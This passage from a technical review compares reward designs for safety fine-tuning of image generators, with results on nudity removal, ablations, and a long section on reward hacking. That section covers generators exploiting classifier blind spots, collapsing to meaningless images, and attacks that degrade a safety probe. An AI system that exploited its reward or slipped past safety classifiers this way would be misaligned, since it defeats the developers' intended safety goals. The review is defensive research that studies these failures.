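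When *ShieldDiff* used both terms, NudeNet detected no unsafe body parts in 97.8% of its images for the 931 sexual prompts in I2P. The rate was 83.3% for SafeGen and 97.1% for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers a generator away from unsafe concepts without training. The 0.7-point gap between *ShieldDiff* and Safe Latent Diffusion is about one standard error at this sample size, so it could easily be due to chance. NudeNet also supplied the training reward, which biases the comparison in *ShieldDiff*'s favor.

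The difference is more convincing on harmless prompts. On COCO captions, the average CLIP similarity was 26.39 for the original model, 26.25 for *ShieldDiff* and 23.61 for Safe Latent Diffusion. FID rose from 19.6 to 24.6 with *ShieldDiff* and to 36.0 with Safe Latent Diffusion. *ShieldDiff* therefore removed about as much nudity as Safe Latent Diffusion, a strong method that needs no training, and did less damage to harmless images. This is plausibly because its reward includes a CLIP term, which also means that the CLIP score is not a neutral measure of the result.

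Adding similarity to the original prompt brings back the conflict between fidelity and safety. ForceForget avoids this by building a clean description from the image itself. During training, the generator draws pictures for a handful of blunt prompts, including "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic". An image-captioning model then describes each picture, and a filter deletes sexual keywords from the caption. "A nude woman with blond hair" becomes "a woman with blond hair", and CLIP measures how well the picture matches the shortened caption. The whole reward is the sum of two parts, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

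safety = p(neutral) − 2 p(porn)

alignment = CLIP(image, cleaned caption) + CLIP(image, "a photo of person wearing cloth")

The two probabilities come from a public image classifier. Han and Li added the fixed phrase about clothing to stop the generator from drifting towards arbitrary images late in training. The phrase serves much the same purpose as the safe anchor phrases in SafeDiffusion-R1, so a good part of this classifier-based reward is an embedding reward.

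On the full I2P benchmark, ForceForget reduced NudeNet detections on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 810 to 38, of which 28 were feet, bellies and armpits. CLIP similarity on COCO captions fell from 31.33 to 30.53, and FID rose from 19.59 to 26.73. Han and Li also tried three collections of adversarial prompts that other researchers had already published, so nobody had tuned them to defeat ForceForget. On two of them, every image from the original model contained nudity and none from ForceForget did. On the third, 99.63% of ForceForget's images contained no nudity.

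The reward only partly explains this result. Han and Li found that ordinary DDPO training with it was slow to remove nudity thoroughly, so they added a "safe adapter", a small trainable layer that changes how the generator uses the last four tokens of the text embedding. In short prompts, those tokens are padding, so the adapter can weaken the unsafe content without disturbing the meaningful words at the front.

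They also trained once with only the classifier and once with only the CLIP terms. This is the closest known experiment to a direct comparison of the two reward sources. The table gives the share of the 931 sexual I2P prompts for which NudeNet found no nudity, and the CLIP similarity on 1,000 COCO captions.

| Epoch | Classifier only: no nudity | Classifier only: CLIP | CLIP terms only: no nudity | CLIP terms only: CLIP |
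|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.76% | 31.05 | 91.94% | 31.15 |
| 20 | 90.12% | 30.64 | 92.48% | 31.05 |
| 30 | 95.70% | 30.26 | 93.56% | 31.02 |
| 40 | 96.24% | 21.16 | 93.45% | 30.94 |
| 50 | 96.13% | 29.84 | 93.89% | 31.01 |

(The 21.16 is probably a misprint for something near 30, given the values around it.)

After 50 epochs, NudeNet flagged about 57 of the 931 images with the CLIP terms and 36 with the classifier, though the CLIP terms did better for the first 20 epochs. Han and Li's conclusion that the model has difficulty removing nudity when trained on the CLIP terms alone therefore seems too harsh. The classifier-only model became steadily worse at following harmless prompts, as one would expect when the reward doesn't depend on the prompt.

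A pornography classifier also has an advantage on I2P's sexual prompts, so a two-point lead there is small. These CLIP terms are cruder than a safety direction because they reward resemblance to clothed people but don't penalize resemblance to unsafe phrases.

A further experiment casts doubt on even the two-point lead. With equal weights on safety and alignment, 60 epochs of training left nudity in 2% of the images. Doubling the weight on safety raised that share to 18%, when it should have lowered it or left it unchanged. Doubling the weight on alignment instead raised it to 9%. Training may be very sensitive to the size of the reward, or results may vary a great deal between runs. Either way, single runs can't settle a difference as small as the one in the table. The table does support adding a prompt-matching term to a classifier, because the decline in CLIP similarity is steady and has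 an obvious cause.

### A detector as the whole reward

For nudity, Vysotskyi and colleagues left that term out and relied on their public detector alone.

Their training prompts are captions of images from a public dataset with five categories (drawings, hentai, neutral, porn and "sexy"). They had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each image in 15 to 25 words, in the style of a Stable Diffusion prompt, and instructed it to mention any nudity, revealing clothing or suggestive poses. They used a random tenth of the dataset to train the critic and a separate fifth to train the generator. The prompts range from harmless to explicit, which gives the detector some borderline cases to score, and they are much more varied than ForceForget's single-word prompts.

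For each complete denoising run, the detector scores the finished image, and the critic learns to predict that score from the image at every intermediate stage. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual scores. The critic also receives the step number, which rescales and shifts its internal features so that it can process a very noisy image differently from a nearly finished one. It keeps training alongside the generator because the generator's images keep changing.

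Suppose the finished image scores 0.9. If the critic predicted 0.5 at an early step and 0.85 near the end, the advantages at those steps are +0.4 and +0.05. The early step gets more credit because the outcome was still uncertain then.

Subtracting the prediction doesn't change what the generator learns on average. Write V for the critic's prediction at a given step. V depends on the current noisy image but not on the random draw that comes next, so its average contribution to the update is

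V · ∫ ∇p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) dxₜ₋₁ = V · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible draws must add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. These changes sum to zero, and they still do when each is multiplied by the same V. The critic therefore removes noise from the updates without adding bias, even when its predictions are poor.

The critic's predictions are often poor. In a test on the twenty object classes, with images from all stages of denoising, a critic that received the step number identified the right class 43.25% of the time, compared with 29.75% for one that didn't. Guessing would give 5%. Vysotskyi and colleagues also found that their method learned faster and reached a higher reward than DDPO, which has no critic. But the reward in that comparison was an aesthetics score, and they don't report a nudity experiment without the critic. Because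 the aesthetics score is built on CLIP embeddings, the result suggests that a critic would help an embedding reward too.

NudeNet, a different detector from the one in the reward, made 40 detections on the trained model's I2P images, compared with 743 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of a separate set of nudity prompts succeeded as written, but 9.67% succeeded after an attack rewrote them. This is a good result by the field's standards. The same attack raised the success rate against ESD from 20% to 76%, though two other unlearning methods did better, at 7% and 2%.

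The 40 remaining detections are less reassuring, because 17 are of female breasts, 7 of buttocks and 2 of male genitalia. SafeDiffusion-R1 left 31 detections, but only 3 were of female breasts, genitalia or buttocks. The two experiments used different base models and prompts, and their counts before training differ by about a hundred, so the comparison doesn't show that eight phrases work better than a trained detector. Still, if training on labelled images gave a much sharper boundary than phrases do, one would expect the trained detector to do better on nudity, the harm for which labels are easiest to find.

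The model doesn't seem to have learned to draw blank walls, though a blank wall should score very well under this reward. On 30,000 prompts from a benchmark called MJHQ, its CLIP similarity was 30.27, compared with 31.34 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A model that drew blank walls would score far lower. The drop is still a real loss, and a concept-erasure method called CPE also reached 40 detections with a similarity of 31.19.

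The way reinforcement learning works probably explains this. Training can only reinforce images that the generator already produces, and given a prompt about a person, Stable Diffusion sometimes draws the person clothed but rarely draws a wall. Once the detector's probability is close to zero, a wall would earn almost no more reward than a clothed person, so training does little to push the model further from the prompt. Vysotskyi and colleagues similarly attribute whatever the generator retains to the limited updates and the original model's tendencies. They include no separate protection for harmless prompts, and they expect retention to get worse on prompts unlike those in training. To address this, they suggest combining several rewards, which would bring their method closer to *ShieldDiff* and ForceForget.

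The paper doesn't report FID for the nudity model, so the effect of the nudity training on the look of ordinary images is unknown. The FID it does report, 68.43, comes from the object-removal experiments, where it is neither the best nor the worst of the methods.

### Scoring the image while it forms

A critic predicts the final reward, but the detector still scores only the finished image. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026, not the Han and Li of ForceForget) use a classifier's judgement to give a reward at several points during generation. They leave the generator's weights unchanged and train a small controller that adjusts its predictions as it runs.

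Their method relies on the fact that an unfinished image already contains a forecast of the finished one. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the picture, z, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. At step t the network predicts the noise ε in the current version, and removing all of that noise at once gives an estimate of the clean picture:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε) / √ᾱₜ

Here ᾱₜ measures how much of the original signal remains at that step. The estimate is blurry at first, but Han and Lee found that its similarity to the finished image in CLIP's embedding space exceeded 0.90 with 15 steps left and 0.95 with 10 left.

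Decoding every estimate and running safety classifiers on it would be slow, so the method does this only once, on 5,000 denoising runs without any intervention, to collect training data. NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service each score the decoded estimate, and the risk score is 0.4 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A safety probe, a small network with about 0.4 million parameters, learns to predict that score directly from the compressed estimate. Its loss combines a penalty for wrong yes-or-no judgements, with 0.5 as the threshold, and a smaller penalty for missing the exact score.

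The moderation service weakens the argument that developers can audit a classifier. It supplies more than half of the risk score, but Han and Lee don't explain how it scored images, and the version they name, "text-moderation-latest", sounds like a model for text. An outside company runs the service and can change what "latest" refers to, although Han and Lee plan to release the scores they obtained. Developers who want the benefits of auditing need a classifier whose weights and test results they can inspect.

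The controller acts on classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for making images follow their prompts. At each step, the sampler runs the network with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference:

ε_base = ε_without + 7.5 (ε_with − ε_without)

Han and Lee add a third run with a prompt describing an unsafe concept. For each number in the prediction, they check whether the user's prompt and the unsafe concept push it in the same direction. If they do, and the unsafe push is not negligible, d is the smaller of the two pushes. Otherwise d is zero. The controller outputs a strength a between 0 and 1, and the sampler continues with

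ε_new = ε_base − 3 a d

The controller can weaken an unsafe request but never reverse it. Suppose the user's prompt pushes one number up by 0.2 and the unsafe concept pushes it up by 0.3. Guidance multiplies the prompt's push by 7.5, to 1.5. At full strength the controller subtracts 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, which leaves 0.9. Since d can never exceed the prompt's own push, the controller can remove at most 3/7.5, or 40%, of the prompt's influence on any number. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it acts at only 9 of the 50 steps.

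Han and Lee's system is another hybrid. It takes the direction of the correction from a written description of something unsafe, as SafeDiffusion-R1 does. The measurement from a classifier trained on labelled data affects only the strength of the correction.

At each intervention the controller receives the reward

r = w (risk before − risk after) − 0.001 a² − 0.05 ‖z − z_base‖²

The weight w rises from 0.1 to 1.0 over the denoising run because later estimates are more reliable. If the predicted risk falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when w is 0.6, the first term is 0.18. The second term penalizes strong interventions, but it can never exceed 0.001, so it can hardly discourage them. The third term measures how far the intervention has moved the image from where it would otherwise have gone, and probably provides most of the restraint on the controller.

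The finished image receives a further reward equal to its aesthetics score, minus its risk score from the full classifiers, plus half its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The aesthetics score runs from 1 to 10, while the other two stay roughly between 0 and 1. Without rescaling, a half-point gain in the aesthetics score would raise the reward as much as cutting the risk score from 1 to 0.5.

Han and Lee trained a controller for each of three generators on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 harmless captions, then tested the controllers on 647 other I2P prompts. They also rewrote the test prompts with four known attack methods. The figures below are the share of images with a risk score above 0.5. SAFREE requires no training and filters unsafe concepts out of the prompt's embedding and the developing image.

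| Generator and prompts | Original | SAFREE | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary I2P | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, ordinary I2P | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, adversarial | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, ordinary I2P | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0, adversarial | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

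The controller cuts the rate of inappropriate images by at least half. Its lead over SAFREE is narrow: the two tie on two of the three generators for ordinary prompts, and the gaps on adversarial prompts are two to four points. Han and Lee report that the difference in the underlying risk scores is statistically significant on all three generators, and the controller also does better in most of these comparisons when measured with Q16, which was not used in training. Even so, SAFREE comes close without labels or training, which matters to anyone choosing a method.

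The controller degrades image quality somewhat less than SAFREE does. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID rose from 14.43 to 15.76 with the controller and to 17.12 with SAFREE, while CLIP similarity fell from 0.33 to 0.30 and 0.29, respectively. The adversarial test may be easier than its name implies. On the same model, both methods let through fewer unsafe images on the adversarial prompts than on the ordinary ones, which suggests that the attacks were not designed to defeat these defences.

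Han and Lee then removed parts of the system, again on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Version | Ordinary I2P | Adversarial | FID | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.19 | 0.17 | 15.76 | 0.31 |
| No stepwise rewards | 0.31 | 0.29 | 15.92 | 0.29 |
| No final rewards | 0.22 | 0.19 | 18.43 | 0.27 |
| No check that the pushes agree | 0.23 | 0.20 | 17.84 | 0.27 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 0.22 | 0.20 | 16.12 | 0.29 |

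The full system scores 0.19 on ordinary prompts here and 0.21 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though its figures for the separate categories of harm average 0.19. The difference of 0.02 is as large as the gap between the controller and its nearest competitor.

The stepwise rewards have a much larger effect. Without them, the controller gets less than halfway from the original 0.41 to the full system's 0.19, even though the final reward still includes the complete safety classifiers. Rewarding the controller at each intervention for lowering the risk makes the same safety signal far more useful. Removing the final rewards barely affects safety but clearly harms image quality, which fits the results of *ShieldDiff* and ForceForget with classifiers alone. But the test removes the aesthetics, safety and prompt-matching terms together, so it can't show which of them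 protects image quality.

How often the controller acts also matters. Intervening at every step lowered the rate on ordinary prompts to 0.17 but slowed generation. Intervening every sixth step instead of every fifth raised the rate from 0.21 to 0.34. Han and Lee attribute this increase to unsafe content having more time to develop between interventions. That may be right, but the increase is surprisingly large for a change from nine interventions to eight.

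The most distinctive test of the controller switches from a safe prompt to an unsafe one during denoising and adds a small disturbance designed to raise the risk score. When the switch came at the halfway point, 72% of the original model's images were inappropriate, compared with 68% under SAFREE and 33% under the controller. When the switch came with only 15 steps left, the controller had less time to respond and its rate was 48%. This shows that the controller can react to changes that a check on the prompt would miss. The threat is rather artificial, since anyone able to switch prompts and edit the image during generation could probably also turn off the controller.

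The whole approach has the same limitation, because the generator remains as capable of producing harmful images as before. ShieldDiff, ForceForget and Vysotskyi and colleagues' method change the weights, so there is no separate component to switch off. Han and Lee's results are good evidence that a classifier can provide a useful training signal at intermediate steps, but only indirect evidence about what would happen if the generator were trained on it.

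A classifier is most valuable as a reward when the developer intends to release the generator's weights. A company that runs the generator on its own servers may not need reinforcement learning. *InGuard* (2026) also applies a detector to an estimate of the clean image partway through denoising, but uses the result to intercept unsafe requests. Combined with a prompt check and an adjustment to the embeddings of risky prompts, this gave safety rates of 97.9% to 98.8% on five openly released generators without changing their weights.

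All of these experiments used openly released generators, so they don't show which rewards commercial developers use. Safety is also a minor topic in research on reinforcement learning for image generation. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* sorts the text-to-image work that builds on *Flow-GRPO* into seven categories, including reasoning, multi-objective alignment, and test-time scaling, and none of them is safety.

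## How each reward can be exploited during training

Most of the evidence on reward hacking comes from rewards for beauty or faithfulness to the prompt, since safety is a minor topic in this research. That evidence is relevant to safety rewards because the training loop is the same and SafeDiffusion-R1 builds its safety score on HPSv2, one of those rewards.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) formally defines reward hacking using two rewards: the proxy, which is used in training, and the true reward, which represents what the developers want. The proxy is hackable if some model that maximises it has a lower average true reward than the original model, which means the developers would have been better off not training at all. Many papers use the term more loosely, for any run in which the reward keeps rising while the images get worse.

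The true reward in safety training is for images that contain nothing harmful and still show the rest of what the user asked for. A generator can exploit the proxy reward by producing unsafe images that score as safe, or safe images that leave out the rest of the request.

### Shortcuts to a high quality score

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards and compared what went wrong. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a combination of those two, and ORM, a multimodal language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt. Janus-Pro isn't a diffusion model, since it builds images from tokens much like a language model builds text, but researchers also use these rewards with diffusion models.

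Each reward mostly improved the scores most similar to it and made others worse. HPS led to over-saturated colours and less accurate compositions, and the scores in that run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200 of about 3,000. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes with the requested object in the middle. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier gains, but the colours stayed unnatural.

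All four rewards also allowed malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, one with such artefacts and one without, and counted how often each reward model gave the clean image the higher score. HPS did so 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward did best among the existing models, at 68% with ties counted as half.

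SafeDiffusion-R1 probably inherits this weakness from HPSv2. If safety training produced a clothed person with three arms, the reward might not fall at all.

To remedy this, Hong and colleagues add a reward called ArtifactReward. They ask a general vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and use the probability of "no" relative to "yes" as the score. An automatic procedure uses about 200 labelled images to improve the wording of the question without retraining the model. It collects the mistakes made with the current wording, proposes revisions and keeps the ones that work best. The resulting reward scored the clean image higher in 80% of the pairs, though that figure would be optimistic if the pairs overlap with the images used for tuning.

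They then trained with and without the extra reward and had GPT-4o grade the images on the WISE benchmark. The overall score gives most weight to how well the image fits the prompt.

| Janus-Pro size | Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
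| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

ArtifactReward improved realism considerably but reduced aesthetic appeal somewhat, perhaps because part of that appeal came from exaggerated colours. In the table, GPT-4o rated the smaller model better than the original on every measure after HPS training, so only the larger model meets He and colleagues' strict definition of hacking.

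Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that rewards are easier to exploit when they often fail to predict which image people prefer. In their tests, CLIP picked the preferred image 60.3% of the time and HPS 72.9%, compared with 88.5% for the best model. When they trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone for 400 steps, its CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while its HPS score fell by 2.8% and its score from the best model fell by 4.4%. The accuracy figures measure general preference, so CLIP and HPSv2 could still be good at recognising nudity. But they cast doubt on the prompt-matching part of the steered reward, which comes directly from HPSv2.

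Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes to an image alter a classifier's output but not what people see. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how far the reward dropped when they changed each image slightly in the direction that lowered the reward most. The larger the drop, the lower the images scored on two other preference models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. This evidence is only suggestive, because the drop and the scores both change during training and could be correlated for that reason alone.

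Their remedy is to score each image by the lowest reward in its immediate neighbourhood, so that a fragile high score no longer counts. A safety classifier is also a neural network, so it may be just as fragile. Such tricks should be harder to learn with GRPO than with Kim and Sim's training method, because GRPO only receives scores for finished images. Their method follows the reward's gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should change.

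### Penalties for drifting away from the original model

The usual precaution against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to a reference copy. He et al. argue that applying the penalty to every image slows learning, because the reference is usually worse than the model that training is meant to produce. *GARDO* applies it only to images whose reward looks untrustworthy.

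*GARDO* calculates each image's uncertainty by taking the share of the other images in the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracting the average share that it beats on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60, which suggests that its training reward is too high. The method penalises only the images with the highest uncertainty, roughly 10% of them, and He et al. report that this was enough to prevent hacking. *GARDO* also updates the reference copy from time to time and gives extra credit to good images that add variety.

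Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) found in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* that the standard penalty mainly delays reward hacking. Once a run with the penalty reached the same reward as a run without it, its images had much the same faults.

*Flow-GRPO* reached a more favourable conclusion because a well-chosen penalty kept its images varied at an equally high reward. The two findings could both be right, since a penalty may preserve variety without correcting what the reward gets wrong. Liang and colleagues call the similarity between their runs qualitative, so their finding deserves less weight than a measured comparison would.

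These studies concern quality, human preference or faithfulness to the prompt, and none trained a generator on a safety reward. The best evidence on training with a safety reward comes from experiments in the SafeDiffusion-R1 paper.

### Six safety rewards on the same generator

Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several alternatives to steering and used NudeNet to score the results on nudity prompts. In the table below, a lower unsafe score is better. The FID values are much higher than in the paper's main results, so they are comparable only with one another.

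| Reward | Harmless prompts | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe score | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.91 |
| SafeCLIP | 100,000 | 1,900 | 0.816 | 28.23 | 93.27 |
| SafeCLIP | 2,000 | 1,900 | 0.700 | 28.41 | 91.84 |
| SafeCLIP | 7,000 | 1,900 | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.59 |
| SafeCLIP with LLaVA penalty | 7,000 | 1,900 | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.40 |
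| CLIP similarity × −1 | – | 1,500 | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.49 |
| Steering | 7,000 | 1,900 | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.52 |

Multiplying the CLIP score by −1 led to clear reward hacking. This reward increases as the image gets further from the unsafe prompt, so for "a naked woman on a beach", a meaningless smear scores higher than a clothed woman on a beach. Kumar and colleagues report that the model ended up generating structureless images that matched no prompt, safe or unsafe. NudeNet finds little nudity in such images, so the unsafe score of 0.018 looks excellent. The degradation is visible only in the FID of 167.49 and the low CLIP similarity.

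A negated similarity also keeps rising as images move further from the prompt. By contrast, the reward that Vysotskyi and colleagues used levels off once a picture looks safe, which helps explain why their generator kept drawing recognisable scenes. The training prompts may have mattered as well, since Vysotskyi and colleagues used prompts ranging from harmless to explicit, while Kumar and colleagues used only unsafe ones here.

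SafeCLIP rewards similarity to harmless prompts and penalises similarity to unsafe ones. Its unsafe score is 0.700 with 2,000 harmless prompts, 0.246 with 7,000 and 0.816 with 100,000, which follows no obvious pattern. According to an appendix, the largest run used only harmless prompts, which would explain its poor score but contradicts the table. The gap between the other two runs could come from the kind of harmless prompts used or from chance.

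The fairest comparison for steering is SafeCLIP with the same numbers of prompts. Steering reduced the unsafe score to 0.002, compared with 0.246 for SafeCLIP, with nearly the same CLIP similarity and FID. The formula may not be the only cause of this large difference. Steering uses HPSv2, whereas the table credits SafeCLIP to the researchers who introduced Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to remove unsafe concepts. If Kumar and colleagues used that version, the underlying models differed too, and a model that has lost its unsafe concepts may penalise them poorly.

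In the same two runs, SafeDiffusion-R1 raised FID by 7.6 points with steering and by 8.7 with SafeCLIP. If the SafeCLIP run did not use HPSv2, then HPSv2's bias toward polished images can't fully explain the increase, and the composition prompts may be partly responsible.

The LLaVA variant subtracts a fixed amount, such as 5 points, whenever LLaVA judges that an image matches an unsafe description. Similarity scores differ by only a few hundredths, so the penalty overwhelms them. For example, a group with rewards of 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 and, after the penalty, −4.75 has advantages of +0.57, +0.58, +0.59 and −1.73. The generator learns almost nothing from this group about which of the three unpenalised images is best. If LLaVA missed an explicit image, it would be reinforced as strongly as the safe ones, and a harmless image wrongly flagged would get the full −1.73. Kumar and colleagues report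 occasional distortions, which they attribute to penalising borderline safe images.

The table is good evidence that steering beats cruder ways of using embeddings, but it provides no evidence that steering beats a trained safety classifier, because none of the rewards in it is a classifier trained to separate safe images from unsafe ones. LLaVA comes closest, but it is a general vision-language model, and its verdict is used as an all-or-nothing penalty. NudeNet is used only to measure the results.

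### When the phrases describe the wrong thing

Steering can also fail. The variant with more anchors used a more diverse set of phrases written by ChatGPT, and its GenEval score collapsed to 10.8. Kumar and colleagues attribute the collapse to "hard anchor constraints".

The choice of safe phrases may provide a more specific explanation. The longer list in the appendix includes "a delicious food photograph", "a cute animal photo" and "a crisp product photo on a neutral background", which describe subjects and styles. When the average of these phrases helps to define the safety direction, it points towards pleasant stock photography as well as away from nudity. A generator could then raise its reward by making everything look like a product photo.

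GenEval's prompts are harmless, so this would matter most if the code steers every prompt, as the paper's Algorithm 1 does. But the failed run may not have used these phrases, because the appendix lists the longer set under a different run, which trained on more than 30,000 safety prompts and scored 48.8 on GenEval.

Whatever the exact cause, adding more descriptions of safe images didn't make the reward safer to optimise. A developer could check a new list of descriptions before training by using it to score ordinary images. If pictures of food and pets score far above equally harmless ones of benches and buses, the direction reflects something other than safety.

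### What a classifier misses

Every classifier makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning can train the generator to exploit them. Suppose that, for some unsafe prompt, the generator produces an explicit image 98% of the time and a clothed one 2% of the time. These rates are plausible, since the original model's average unsafe score in the table above was 0.99. Suppose also that the classifier recognises every clothed image as safe but misses 4% of the explicit ones. The images it passes will then include the 2% that are clothed and 0.98 × 0.04, or about 3.9%, that are explicit. About two thirds of the images with a high reward would therefore be explicit.

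Whether the images a classifier misses ruin training depends on what they have in common. If the misses are random, the generator can't learn to exploit them, and producing clothed images is the only consistent way to earn the reward. If the classifier tends to miss a particular style or type of scene, the generator can learn to produce more images of that kind. The classifier's average error rate on a test set doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

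An embedding reward has the same problem wherever its phrases fail to separate safe images from unsafe ones. A trained classifier probably makes fewer mistakes on the harms in its training data, but no published study compares the two when a model is trained to maximize them.

More is known about how generators come to produce safe but irrelevant images. In ForceForget's experiment with the classifier alone, the images' similarity to harmless prompts declined steadily, but this was much milder than the collapse caused by the negated CLIP score. So far, generators trained with classifier rewards have followed prompts somewhat less closely but remained usable. These experiments were fairly short, though, and longer training could weaken prompt-following further.

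### When every image already looks safe

Successful safety training creates a problem of its own in GRPO. Consider a group of four images that a classifier gives the following probabilities of being safe:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Advantage | −0.30 | +0.90 | −1.51 | +0.90 |

All four images are almost certainly safe. Their scores have a mean of 0.99825 and a standard deviation of about 0.0008. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, differences of 0.001 or 0.002 become advantages from about −1.5 to +0.9. These advantages are about as large as those in a group that contains one explicit image and three safe ones.

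At this level, the classifier's score may depend on the lighting, the background or how much of the frame a person fills. The generator will learn to adjust those features as if they affected safety. As training succeeds, more groups look like this one, so a growing share of the updates is based on score differences unrelated to safety.

Kumar and colleagues limit advantages to between −5 and +5 to prevent extreme values, but the limit never takes effect because no advantage in a group of 16 images can exceed the square root of 15, or about 3.87.

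Methods with a critic avoid the problem if they don't divide by the group's standard deviation. Vysotskyi and colleagues subtract the critic's prediction from the reward. If the prediction is 0.998, the four advantages are 0, +0.001, −0.001 and +0.001, so the generator barely changes. Han and Lee also use a learned critic instead of group normalisation, as do Liang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues generate only one image per prompt, so they have no group to normalise.

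Developers who prefer GRPO could instead increase δ, the constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation. With δ = 0.01, the advantages above would shrink to between −0.12 and +0.07, while those in a group with a standard deviation of 0.036 would keep 78% of their usual size. Developers could also cap the safety score at, say, 0.95. All four images would then get the same score, so training would not favor any of them.

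Adding a prompt-matching term helps too. If the four images also earn 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30 for matching the prompt, the combined advantages are −1.39, −0.26, +0.24 and +1.40. The matching scores alone would give nearly the same advantages, so the tiny differences in safety no longer matter much.

The steered reward has such a term built in, and its safety part doesn't level off near a ceiling. The drawback is that the reward keeps pushing the style of the images after the safety problem is gone. In a group of four fully clothed images, steering still favours the one that most resembles "a wholesome, PG-rated photo".

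### How well a safety probe holds up

A classifier may also become less accurate because training changes the images it classifies. Han and Lee tested this with their safety probe, which was trained to predict how two larger detectors would classify images from the unmodified generator.

AUROC measures the probe's accuracy as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unsafe image a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect probe would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5. The AUROC was 0.96 on images from the unmodified generator and 0.94 on images shifted by the trained controller. The share of unsafe images that the probe missed rose from 4% to 6%.

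The decline is small, which is encouraging, but the controller can only weaken part of the prompt's influence at a few denoising steps, so it can't shift the images very far. A generator whose own weights change over thousands of updates could move much further from the probe's training data. The test also measures the probe's agreement with the two larger detectors rather than with human judgement, and Han and Lee acknowledge that the probe may not recognise unsafe concepts that those detectors miss.

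Deliberate attacks, which add small disturbances to the developing image to produce unsafe results, also reduced the probe's accuracy. Its AUROC fell to 0.91 under a basic attack, 0.87 under an attack that also tried to fool the probe, and 0.83 under the strongest attack, which took the whole control system into account and caused the probe to miss 17% of unsafe images. Reinforcement learning searches for a classifier's errors less directly, but it rewards them when they occur, so these figures give some idea of how much accuracy could be lost under a strong optimiser.

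The controller's reward has another possible loophole. At each intervention, it rewards a fall in predicted risk, giving more weight to falls towards the end of denoising. Suppose the risk rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the weight is 0.1, then falls back to 0.5 when the weight is 1.0. The controller loses 0.03 and later gains 0.30, although the risk ends where it began. The controller can't raise the risk on purpose, but it could do little at first and get a larger reward by intervening later. Han and Lee don't report that this happened, and waiting might not work, since late interventions have less time to take effect. A constant weight would remove most of the incentive, but it would count the blurry early estimates as much as the later ones.

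### Weighing the remedies

Combining several rewards is the best-supported way to reduce reward hacking. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone produced the right objects in front of missing or simplified backgrounds, and that adding a human-preference reward restored the backgrounds. This made hacking milder and delayed it but did not eliminate it, so they still recommend stopping training early. Combining rewards also lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score, from 0.64 when trained on GenEval alone to 0.50 when trained on GenEval, CLIP and HPS together.

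Averages can make a combined reward look more successful than it is. Ba and colleagues therefore count the images that beat the original model's on every reward. Their method did better than the alternatives they tested, but only 17.1% of its images improved on all four rewards. A safety team could likewise count the images that became safer without getting worse at following the prompt.

When a reward combines a safety classifier with similarity to the original prompt, as in *ShieldDiff*, the image closest to the unsafe prompt scores highest among those the classifier passes. Training would then favour the most explicit images that the classifier misses. *ShieldDiff*'s audit examined images that NudeNet had flagged, so it could not reveal nudity that NudeNet missed. ForceForget's cleaned captions avoid the incentive to match the unsafe prompt, whereas steering only weakens it, because the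 steered target still contains the original prompt.

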